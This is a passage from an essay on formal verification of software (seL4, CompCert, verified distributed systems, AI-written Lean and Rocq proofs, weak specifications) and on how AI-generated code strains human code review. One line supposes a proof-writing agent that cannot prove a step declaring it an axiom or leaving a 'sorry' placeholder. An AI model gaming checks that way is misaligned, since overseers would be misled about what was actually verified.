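The central theorem is that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. This rules out buffer overflows (writes past the end of a piece of memory), for example. In some configurations, further proofs show that the machine code matches the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that a program running on seL4 cannot change another program's data, block its access to resources or read its secrets without permission.

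seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct, that the start-up code leaves the kernel in a sound state, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof about secrets doesn't cover timing, so an attacker might still learn something by measuring how long operations take.

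Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the main verification work began, and verification found another 144. The kernel was still new, so more testing would have found some of these too. The kernel's later record is stronger evidence. According to seL4, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, and others in unverified configurations such as the multicore one. These figures come from the project itself, but the comparison is unusually fair because the verified and unverified code belong to the same kernel.

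Few programs could justify the effort. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that proof effort grows with the square of the size of the code. Scaling up from seL4 on that basis, a program of 100,000 lines would take about 2,000 person-years. That figure is extrapolated from a single project, and code that divides into small, separate pieces should take less work to verify than a tightly connected kernel like seL4. AI systems are also starting to write such proofs in days instead of months.

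### Testing a verified compiler

A correct program can still go wrong if the compiler translates it incorrectly. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that its translation preserves what the program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*.

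Yang and colleagues built a tool called Csmith that generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result under the C standard and ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This majority vote would fail if compilers shared their mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

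"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Six of CompCert's mistranslations came from its front end, which reads the C code and prepares it for translation, and which the proof did not cover. In one case, the compiled program treated `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although the comparison is always true because the right-hand side is either 0 or 1.

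Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the 16 bits available for that number can hold nothing below −32,768. The model did not include this limit, so the proof did not cover it. The midpoint bug had the same kind of cause, but here the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

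Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the verified part that optimises the program, although they found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time testing CompCert, they could find no more wrong translations in its development version. The tests, generated by Csmith, did not cover strings or decimal fractions. CompCert also leaves out some of the aggressive optimisations that other compilers use, which gives it fewer chances to go wrong. That may explain part of the difference, but probably not why they found no middle-end bugs at all. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports of front-end bugs by extending the proof to some of the affected code.

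### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, ran it with simulated network and disk faults, and spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers keep their copies consistent. The protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the proofs covered them. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs, but they found 16 elsewhere:

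| Where the bug lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The shim layer is unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Most of its bugs came from wrong assumptions about how the network and disk behave. Verdi crashed when a client's request arrived in more than one piece. It also deleted its old backup before the new one was safely written, so a crash between the two steps could lose data. Chapar relied on the network never delivering a message twice, so a duplicate message could overwrite a newer value with an old one.

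One of the bugs counted under the shim layer crashed code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each missing entry in a log, and it ran out of memory for those calls when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof was valid, but its model of the machine had unlimited memory.

The worst tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier and read its output. If the underlying solver crashed, the verifier printed a summary followed by an error message, but this program stopped reading after the summary and reported that the code had passed, whether or not it was correct. The solver included with IronFleet did crash, because it came with incompatible libraries.

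The other important gap was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require that each request take effect only once. The code discarded duplicate requests, but it still passed verification after the researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines. The developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they defined the guarantee more narrowly.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues classified 555 bugs reported by users and developers over one year in four unverified systems of the same general kind. Only 12 were in the protocols, while 390 were in management tools and single-server storage. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But the breakdown suggests that proving only the protocols correct would have prevented about 2% of the reported bugs. Some of those 12 may have been among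 the most damaging, and protocol errors are especially hard to find by testing. Even so, preventing most of the bugs would require proving much more of the system correct.

### What to read when the code is proved

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a more recent test, from April 2026, with a very similar result. A Claude agent attacked lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved in Lean. One of the library's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The agent received the code without the proofs, so that it would not give up on code it knew to be verified. In 105 million runs on generated inputs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

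It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that opens archive files had no proofs, and it crashed on a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes in size. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which added 24 to the requested amount of memory without checking that the result fitted in 64 bits. A large enough request wrapped around to an allocation of 23 bytes, and the program could then write far past its end. As in Bloch's article twenty years earlier, an unchecked addition had undermined a program that someone had proved correct. The release notes of Lean (2026) record a fix for the runtime bug on 14 April.

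A team could therefore reasonably leave proved code unread if it concentrated on checking the specification, shim layer and auxiliary tools. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, these typically came to only a few hundred lines, which people can read carefully. Testing also works well on these parts. The researchers wrote tests only for them, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

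The specification needs the most careful review, because a gap in it may cause no failure for years. IronFleet's code handled duplicate requests correctly, although its specification didn't require this, so tests would have passed. But if a coding agent later simplified the code by removing the seven lines that handle duplicates, the verifier would still report success.

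## AI-written proofs and the problem of checking the specification

Proofs took too much work for most software when people had to write them. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would change this, and that teams could then use AI-written code without looking at it. He thought an AI model's mistakes in a proof would do no harm, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. He compared this to using a compiler, since hardly anyone reads the machine code it produces.

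For this to work, AI has to write proofs cheaply, the checker has to reject invalid ones, and the specification has to state what people want. Kleppmann expected writing specifications to become the hard part, though much less work than writing proofs, and thought AI could help. A year later, he seems to have been right about the proofs but to have slightly underestimated the difficulty of the specifications.

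### Thirteen million lines of proof

In 2025, AI still had difficulty writing proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how a researcher had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, formalise an old paper about programs that run several tasks at once. Claude completed many difficult steps alone, but the researcher thought the job would probably have been quicker by hand. Claude occasionally got a concept wrong without causing an error message, wrote the mistake into its comments, and later relied on those comments.

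In 2026 Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. They finished in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a person about what to prove next. The proof has 13 million lines and is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take five months.

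Mathematicians can accept the proof without reading it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, who has a grant to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem, describes compiling Claude's version and running comparator on it. Comparator confirms that a proof establishes the expected statement, in this case the one already in Mathlib, and that it adds no axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. An agent that cannot prove a step could declare it an axiom or leave Lean's placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof, but a program can detect both. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Kernel bugs like the two that Lean's developers fixed in July remain a small risk.

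The proof also defines many advanced concepts, and nobody needs to check those definitions either. If Claude had got one wrong, the later steps might have failed, but even if they had succeeded, the theorem would still be true, because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

Theorems about software are rarely self-contained. More than 60% of the Lean code in the Galois project consisted of definitions, and many of the theorems were about the things they defined. The researcher trusted the theorems but said that being certain would require carefully auditing the whole formalisation.

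### A program that sorts nothing

Sorting a list of numbers is about as easy to specify as software gets. Suppose a team asks an agent for a sorting program with a proof, and writes this specification:

*For every list, the output is in ascending order.*

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two entries in the wrong order. The proof is trivial, and any proof checker will accept it.

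The team can repair the specification by adding that the output must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. If the specification ignored the number of copies, a program could turn 40, 12, 40 into 12, 40. With this condition and the ordering condition, every list of numbers has exactly one correct output, so any program that meets the specification gives the right answer.

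A sorting program that meets both conditions may still be too slow. It could try every possible arrangement until it finds one in ascending order, but 20 numbers have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements. If the online shop sorts its orders by price, orders with the same price can also come out in any sequence. If the shop wants the oldest of these first, someone has to add a third condition.

This is a weakness in Kleppmann's comparison with compilers. A compiler starts from source code, in which a programmer has already decided what the program does in almost every case. A specification is usually shorter than the code because it leaves some decisions open, and the agent makes them. These decisions are often harmless, but in the first specification they included how to handle the empty list.

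Some specifications are empty in a less obvious way, because they assume something impossible. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, whatever B is. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI models translate mathematics into Lean faithfully. One model received the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. All the specialised translation models in the benchmark made silent changes of this kind, and those best at translating true statements made the most.

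In software, the same mistake could be a precondition that no real input meets. A proof that the shop's discount is correct for totals that are both above €100 and below €50 would be valid but would not apply to any customer.

### Specifications copied from the code

An agent can also take the specification from the code it is supposed to check. If it reads `total > 100` in the shop's program and writes the rule "totals above €100 get 10% off", it can prove that the code follows this rule even though the rule is wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues found the same weakness in tests that models write after seeing faulty code.

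Sometimes the code is the only complete description available. Python has a reference manual, but in unusual cases "Python" means whatever is done by CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, therefore had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each translation against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent had to approve the work. By November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython.

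A faithful copy reproduces the original's mistakes, so checking that the two match cannot reveal them. Even so, the project led to 418 bug reports. Writing a proof about a function forces the author to work out what it does in every case. About 55 of the reported bugs let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory, which is clearly wrong even without a definition of Python.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

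The largest project so far used that fact to avoid writing most of its specifications from scratch. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so programmers had already written fuzz tests for them. A fuzz test is a small program that passes bytes from a fuzzing tool to part of a library, such as the function that opens a file. However long the tool runs, it tries almost none of the possible inputs, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different inputs of just 100 bytes.

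Anthropic and Theorem turned each of these tests into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally.*

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code to stop the program if the condition is false. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them. In a few weeks, Claude covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test enters a library.

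The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

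Because the proofs are about compiled programs, nobody has to trust the compiler. Another advantage, which Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is that programs in many languages compile to the same machine instructions, so one model of the processor works for all of them. But the proofs still rely on the accuracy of that model and of a model of how Linux treats a running program.

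The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers only programs that run a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. A server that uses the same library from several threads could still corrupt its memory.
- It assumes a fixed amount of memory, working hardware, and a program that includes all its libraries in one file instead of loading them when it starts.
- It covers only the parts of a library that the fuzz test reaches.
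- Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof is about the fixed version, so users have to install the fix to benefit.

The programs were also compiled for RISC-V processors, while most servers and personal computers use x86. The RISC-V proofs don't carry over automatically, because a compiler produces different instructions for each kind of processor. x86 is harder to model, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a whole Linux program compiled for x86. This suggests that RISC-V was chosen for convenience and that later projects can do without it.

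Even without these limits, a no-crash proof would not show that a library works correctly. The sorting program that always returns an empty list never crashes. An image library could return a black rectangle for every photograph and still satisfy the theorem, unless an assertion compared the picture with the file. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly notes that automated bug-finding tools seldom catch logic errors, because these errors rarely cause the failures the tools look for.

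I still think the project is a strong result. The proofs rule out the memory errors that attackers exploit, in libraries that people had already fuzzed, some for years. But they are more a replacement for fuzzing than for human review. In a smaller part of the project, Claude did prove that some code does its job. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, correct against RFC 1950, the published description of the format.

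### What people still have to read

If nobody needs to read the proof, the useful measure is how much else people must read and how easily they can get it wrong. Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic software, found this out when it used Claude to check a system called VEIL. VEIL lets someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. The system's security rested on about 30 pages of new mathematics that no outside expert had reviewed, so the company had Claude formalise the main theorems in Lean.

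Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude wrote the proofs largely alone and exposed an error in the paper being verified. One of the protocols was supposed to reveal nothing about the private data, but the proof worked only for a weaker guarantee, under which the protocol may reveal a negligible amount. As far as the team could tell, Claude added no axioms and took no shortcuts.

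The mistakes were in the statements and definitions. Claude repeatedly mixed up the order of "for every" and "there is". For example, "for every lock there is a key that opens it" allows each lock to have a different key, while "there is a key that opens every lock" requires a master key. In Lean the two versions differ by the order of two symbols, and both can look right to a tired reader. Claude also defined an attacker that was too weak, because at each round of the protocol it lacked some information a real attacker would have by then. A proof that VEIL resists this attacker could be valid even if a real attacker could break VEIL.

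Most of the human work went into these definitions, which took dozens of rounds of revision. Dalal notes that a person may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol. The team found most of the mistakes only after Claude built a page that showed each English theorem beside its Lean version. Dalal advises writing the trusted statements by hand and leaving only the proofs to the AI.

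Even so, the formalisation took people only one to two times as long as writing the paper, where ten times is common, and they found it much easier than checking every argument by hand. Kleppmann was right that this is progress. But the readers were cryptographers who had written the paper, and they still missed things at first.

People have more to read when they check the specification of a larger system. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google to prove security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One of these properties, forward secrecy, means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents produced 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, which would fill 520 pages at 50 lines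 a page. The processor model should be reusable for other programs, so people may have less to read for the next project. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

Readers can also misjudge how much a proof covers. In October 2025, Succinct announced a project with the security firm Nethermind to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" in SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people say which properties of which program they have verified.

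### How well AI writes specifications

Most benchmarks measure the easier half of the task, which is meeting a specification rather than writing one. In the vericoding benchmark of 2025, a model is given a finished formal specification and must write a program with a proof that the program meets it. When the benchmark came out, off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, which probably explains some of the gap, though the tasks also differed. These rates are over a year old, and newer models would do better.

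The people who build such benchmarks find specifications hard too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes an audit by AI agents of CLEVER, a benchmark of verified programming tasks in Lean. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 tasks, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted. Some of these are matters of interpretation, so the true share may be well below half. Still, specialists had prepared these small tasks with care, and an ordinary team under a deadline is unlikely to do better.

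Tolmach and Klaus collect results on AI-written specifications and theorem statements. One agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. Almost a third of the statements that compiled therefore had the wrong meaning, which Lean cannot detect. In Verus, AI-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI models that judged these specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

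Another study they cite asked AI models to describe existing systems in TLA+, a language for modelling programs that run on several computers at once. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on how well they matched the real code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, it mostly reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced etcd's protocol. That description passed every automatic check on the TLA+ model but had little to do with etcd's code, so any proof about it would have applied to the protocol as described in the paper.

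Kleppmann called errors in translating between English and formal language "a manageable risk". At these rates, I think the risk is manageable only if someone or something other than the author checks the translation.

### Testing a specification

Teams can test a specification much as they test a program, and several of the tests take little effort. The simplest is to run the verifier on a program that always returns zero or an empty list. If it passes, the specification is too weak. A similar test is to delete or break a piece of the real code and run the verifier again. Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification this way, by disabling seven lines.

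Worked examples also help. For the discount rule, a person might write that a total of €150 should cost €135, not €150, and that a total of €100 should cost €90, not €100. The specification should accept each right price and reject each wrong one. The person needs to know the business but not the formal language. One real input that meets all the assumptions is enough to rule out an impossible assumption like 3ˣ = 5.

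Where an older program already does the same job, a team can test the specification against it. OpenNET describes how Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python. To check the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Random programs may miss the situations where real programs go wrong, and a description that matches CPython also matches its bugs. But this kind of comparison would have shown that Claude's description of etcd was wrong, because it would soon have differed from the real database.

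An agent can run all of these tests with little human help. The tests are good at showing that a specification contradicts itself, an example or an older program, but they cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought of. If the shop's team never considers gift cards, it won't write an example about them.

### Software with a short specification

Whether proofs save any reading depends on what makes a program long. A specification for sorting needs two conditions, but a fast sorting program may have hundreds of lines, because most of the code is there to make it fast. The same is true of compression: lean-zip's theorem that decompression reverses compression fits on four lines. That theorem alone does not require the compressed version to be smaller, so a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. Proofs also suit databases, compilers and encryption fairly well,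 since other people have already written down what these should do and the hard part is doing it fast and without errors.

The shop's discount rule is at the other extreme. A formal specification of it would be the program again in slightly different symbols. Anyone who can check the specification can check the code just as easily, so a proof that the two match adds little. Tax rules, insurance policies and payroll systems are much longer, but they have the same problem because they consist mostly of decisions that somebody could have made differently.

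Keles compares something like a database to a car's engine, which has a simple job that engineers can define exactly, and the user interface to the car's seat, whose comfort no formula defines. He argues that the closer a layer of software is to its users, the less sense it makes to talk of proving it correct, though some of its properties may still be worth proving.

Many of those properties take only a sentence to state, though they may depend on thousands of lines of code. In the online shop, a team might prove that a customer can never see another customer's orders, that the amount charged never falls below zero, or that each payment goes through only once. Trying to prove that no series of purchases leaves a customer with more money than they started with would have exposed the gift card loophole, but only a team already worried about something similar would think to try. Someone still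 has to read the discount rule itself, whether in Lean, in code or in English, and decide whether the shop wants it.

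## Human code review: what it finds, and what happens when AI writes most of the code

Somebody has to notice if the online shop's discount rule lets people buy gift cards at 10% off, and in most teams a code reviewer is the last person who can do so before release. A reviewer can object to anything, from a wrong symbol to the whole idea. But "review" can mean four people spending two hours on a few pages of code, or one person clicking "Approve" without reading any of it. The most impressive figures for review come from the careful kind, while teams whose code comes mostly from AI are moving towards approving code unread.

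### Formal inspections and pull requests

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes the formal inspections that Fagan had introduced at IBM. A moderator ran the meeting, and the designer, the programmer and a tester each had a defined role. They studied the code beforehand, went through it together and recorded each error by type. The programmer then fixed the errors and the moderator checked the fixes. According to O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections*, inspectors also work from checklists of past problems and look for defects without trying to correct them on the spot. Fagan reported that in one business program, design and code inspections caught 82% of all the errors found.

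Few teams work like this today. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes pull request review as a lightweight alternative to inspection. One or more colleagues read the changed lines when they have time, leave comments, and approve the change or ask for another version. They don't hold a meeting, and usually nobody records how long the reviewer spent reading.

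Jones gives the share of defects that each method removes:

| Method | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 85% | 96% |
| Informal peer review | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Desk checking (authors rereading their own work) | 25% | 45% | 55% |
| Automated unit tests | 20% | 40% | 50% |

On average, a colleague's informal review finds only slightly more defects than the author finds by rereading. The order of the rows in Jones's table is more reliable than the numbers. He measures defect removal as a share of the defects the team finds before release plus those customers report in the next 90 days. Defects that stay hidden for longer are missing from that total, so the rates look better than they are. He doesn't publish the data behind the table, and his earlier figure for formal inspections, the 60–65% that LeadDev cites, is well below the table's 85%.

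Still, the difference between the top two rows matters for any team considering dropping review. In the simplest invented example, types and tests leave 425 of 1,000 defects. If review is independent of the other checks, a formal inspection that catches 85% of defects would reduce these to 64, and an informal review that catches 50% would reduce them to about 212. Dropping informal review would double the number of defects that ship, while dropping inspections would multiply it by more than six. If reviewers barely look at the code, dropping review would increase the number by even less.

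### What reviewers comment on

Most code review comments are about things other than defects. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted 570 review comments by subject. People most often said they did reviews to find defects, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors. Twice as many suggested improvements such as clearer names or simpler code. Reviewers said the hardest part was understanding the change.

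*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), also from Microsoft, reported similar results. About 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain.

The data don't support that title, because the share of comments that are about defects is not the share of defects that reviewers find. Suppose a batch of changes contains 30 defects and reviewers write 100 comments, 15 of which each identify a different defect. Only 15% of the comments are about defects, but the reviewers have found half the defects, which is Jones's average for informal review. The Microsoft studies do show that a team loses more than defect detection when it stops reviewing. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviews also spread knowledge of the code and led people to better solutions.

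McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied whether code review affected the number of defects that appeared after release in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK (*The impact of code review coverage and code review participation on software quality*). They measured how many of each component's changes had been reviewed and how much reviewers had taken part. Their model, which allowed for differences such as component size and complexity, associated low review coverage with up to two additional defects in a component, and low participation with up to five.

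This is the best evidence of the group that review reduces defects in use, although a team that neglects review of a component may neglect its tests too. It also suggests that a change approved without discussion should not count the same as one that people discussed. A silent approval, meaning one without any written comment, may come from a careful reader who found nothing wrong or from somebody who barely read the change, and the project's records look the same in both cases.

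### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2011 a contributor added a feature called a heartbeat, in which one computer sends another a short message and gets the same message back, to confirm that the connection still works. The sender also states how long the message is. This line fills in the reply:

`memcpy(bp, pl, payload);`

It copies bytes from the incoming message into the reply, and `payload` is the number of bytes the sender claimed to have sent. The program never compared that number with the real length. An attacker could send one byte and claim to have sent 60,000. The server would return that byte along with almost 60,000 bytes of whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or the server's secret key.

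An OpenSSL developer reviewed the change that introduced the flaw later named Heartbleed, and accepted it on the last day of 2011. The flaw was in released versions for two years before researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon independently found it.

The line above is ordinary C, but the length check that should have come before it was missing. A missing line is hard to notice in a list of changed ones. A checklist with the question "Does the code check every length it receives?" would have prompted the reviewer to look for it. In a memory-safe language, the program would have stopped instead of sending the data. One case can't show how often reviewers miss such defects, but it does show that an approval guarantees only that one person looked at the code and did not see a problem.

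### How fast people can read

Advice on code review usually sets the limit at a few hundred lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, a million lines take

1,000,000 ÷ 400 = 2,500 hours,

or more than 62 weeks of reading for 40 hours a week. Nobody reviews for 40 hours a week. The median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent 6 to 10 hours a week on it, and at 10 hours the million lines would take one person almost five years. A company with 250 reviewers could do it in a week, if the code arrived only once.

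The evidence that slower readers find more defects is weaker than the advice to read slowly suggests. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, analysed records from 2,529 inspections at NASA, which recommends a range for the number of pages inspected per hour. In inspections before 1995, teams that kept to the range found 15.6 defects on average and other teams found 7.4. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Across both periods, teams that kept to the range found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work. Shull and Seaman called these results preliminary, and the teams were inspecting different documents. Reading slowly probably helps, but it takes more work per defect found, which gives a manager who wants more output a reason to shorten the reading time.

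### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* is the most detailed record of what happens to review under that pressure. It follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at one company, which sells customer support software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

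To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in those months, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a new user's output rises by 30% while the colleagues' rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 20%. This works only if the new users would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. The new users' output had shown no upward trend before they started, which supports that assumption but can't prove it, since developers chose when to start and how much to use AI.

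Pull requests per active developer at the company roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that each developer's own use of AI raised the number to about 1.5 times the earlier level. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI, for example from better models that reached everyone at once. Some of their stricter methods give smaller effects, and one gives an effect that is not statistically significant. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

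The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Most of that drop was in reviews with a written comment, which fell from 39% to 21% of pull requests, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, but that doesn't measure how much those reviews catch.

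Percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 by the end, which works out roughly as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but there were also 50% more reviewers, and the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Instead, the number of pull requests approved without comment roughly doubled per reviewer, and about nine times as many changes received no human review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of unreviewed code probably rose even faster.

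Reviewers do not seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Volume more likely explains the decline. Careful review slowed as the queue grew. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which avoided the queue.

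It is less clear that the company had run out of time to read its code. The average active developer changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,500 in April 2026. At 400 lines an hour, a colleague would need 13 hours a month to read the earlier amount and 31 to read the later one. The later figure is about seven hours a week per developer, which is within the range Newman and colleagues found at another company. This estimate omits the time needed to understand the surrounding code and the second reader that some changes need. Even so, a company that doubles its output can probably read all of it if it gives up some of the gain. At ten times the original output, each developer would have to read for about 30 hours a week, leaving little time for anything else.

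These figures come from a single, unusual company with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. The review figures show changes over time, without a comparison group, so other changes in company policy may have contributed.

### Why reverts miss most defects

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier merge) fell slightly, although one might expect more reverts if less careful review let more defects through. The number of reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than the number of pull requests.

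This is somewhat reassuring, because if a large part of the unreviewed code had broken things immediately, developers would have had to undo it. But suppose someone merges the shop's discount rule with `>` instead of `>=`. Months later a customer who paid full price for a €100 basket complains, and a developer corrects the symbol in a new pull request. The correction is a bug fix, not a revert, so the defect never appears in the revert count. The count also leaves out security holes like Heartbleed while they remain undiscovered, and code that works today but will be hard to change next year.

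Reverts also depend on people noticing problems, and a team that reads less of its code may notice fewer. If AI makes fixes quick to write, developers have less reason to revert a faulty change while they work out what went wrong. The study counts how many pull requests are reverts but doesn't trace each one back to the change it undid, so it can't show whether AI-written changes are reverted more often than others.

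The researchers also used their model to estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. This could mean that there were more defects or that developers finally had time to fix old ones. The company's records of reported bugs might have shown which, but the data did not include them.

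The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their own recent work. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that these authors were simply busier. The researchers didn't check whether the fix touched the same files, and they didn't count fixes by colleagues. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they cannot rule out slower damage. Other kinds of data are needed to measure how many defects AI-written code contains.

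### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

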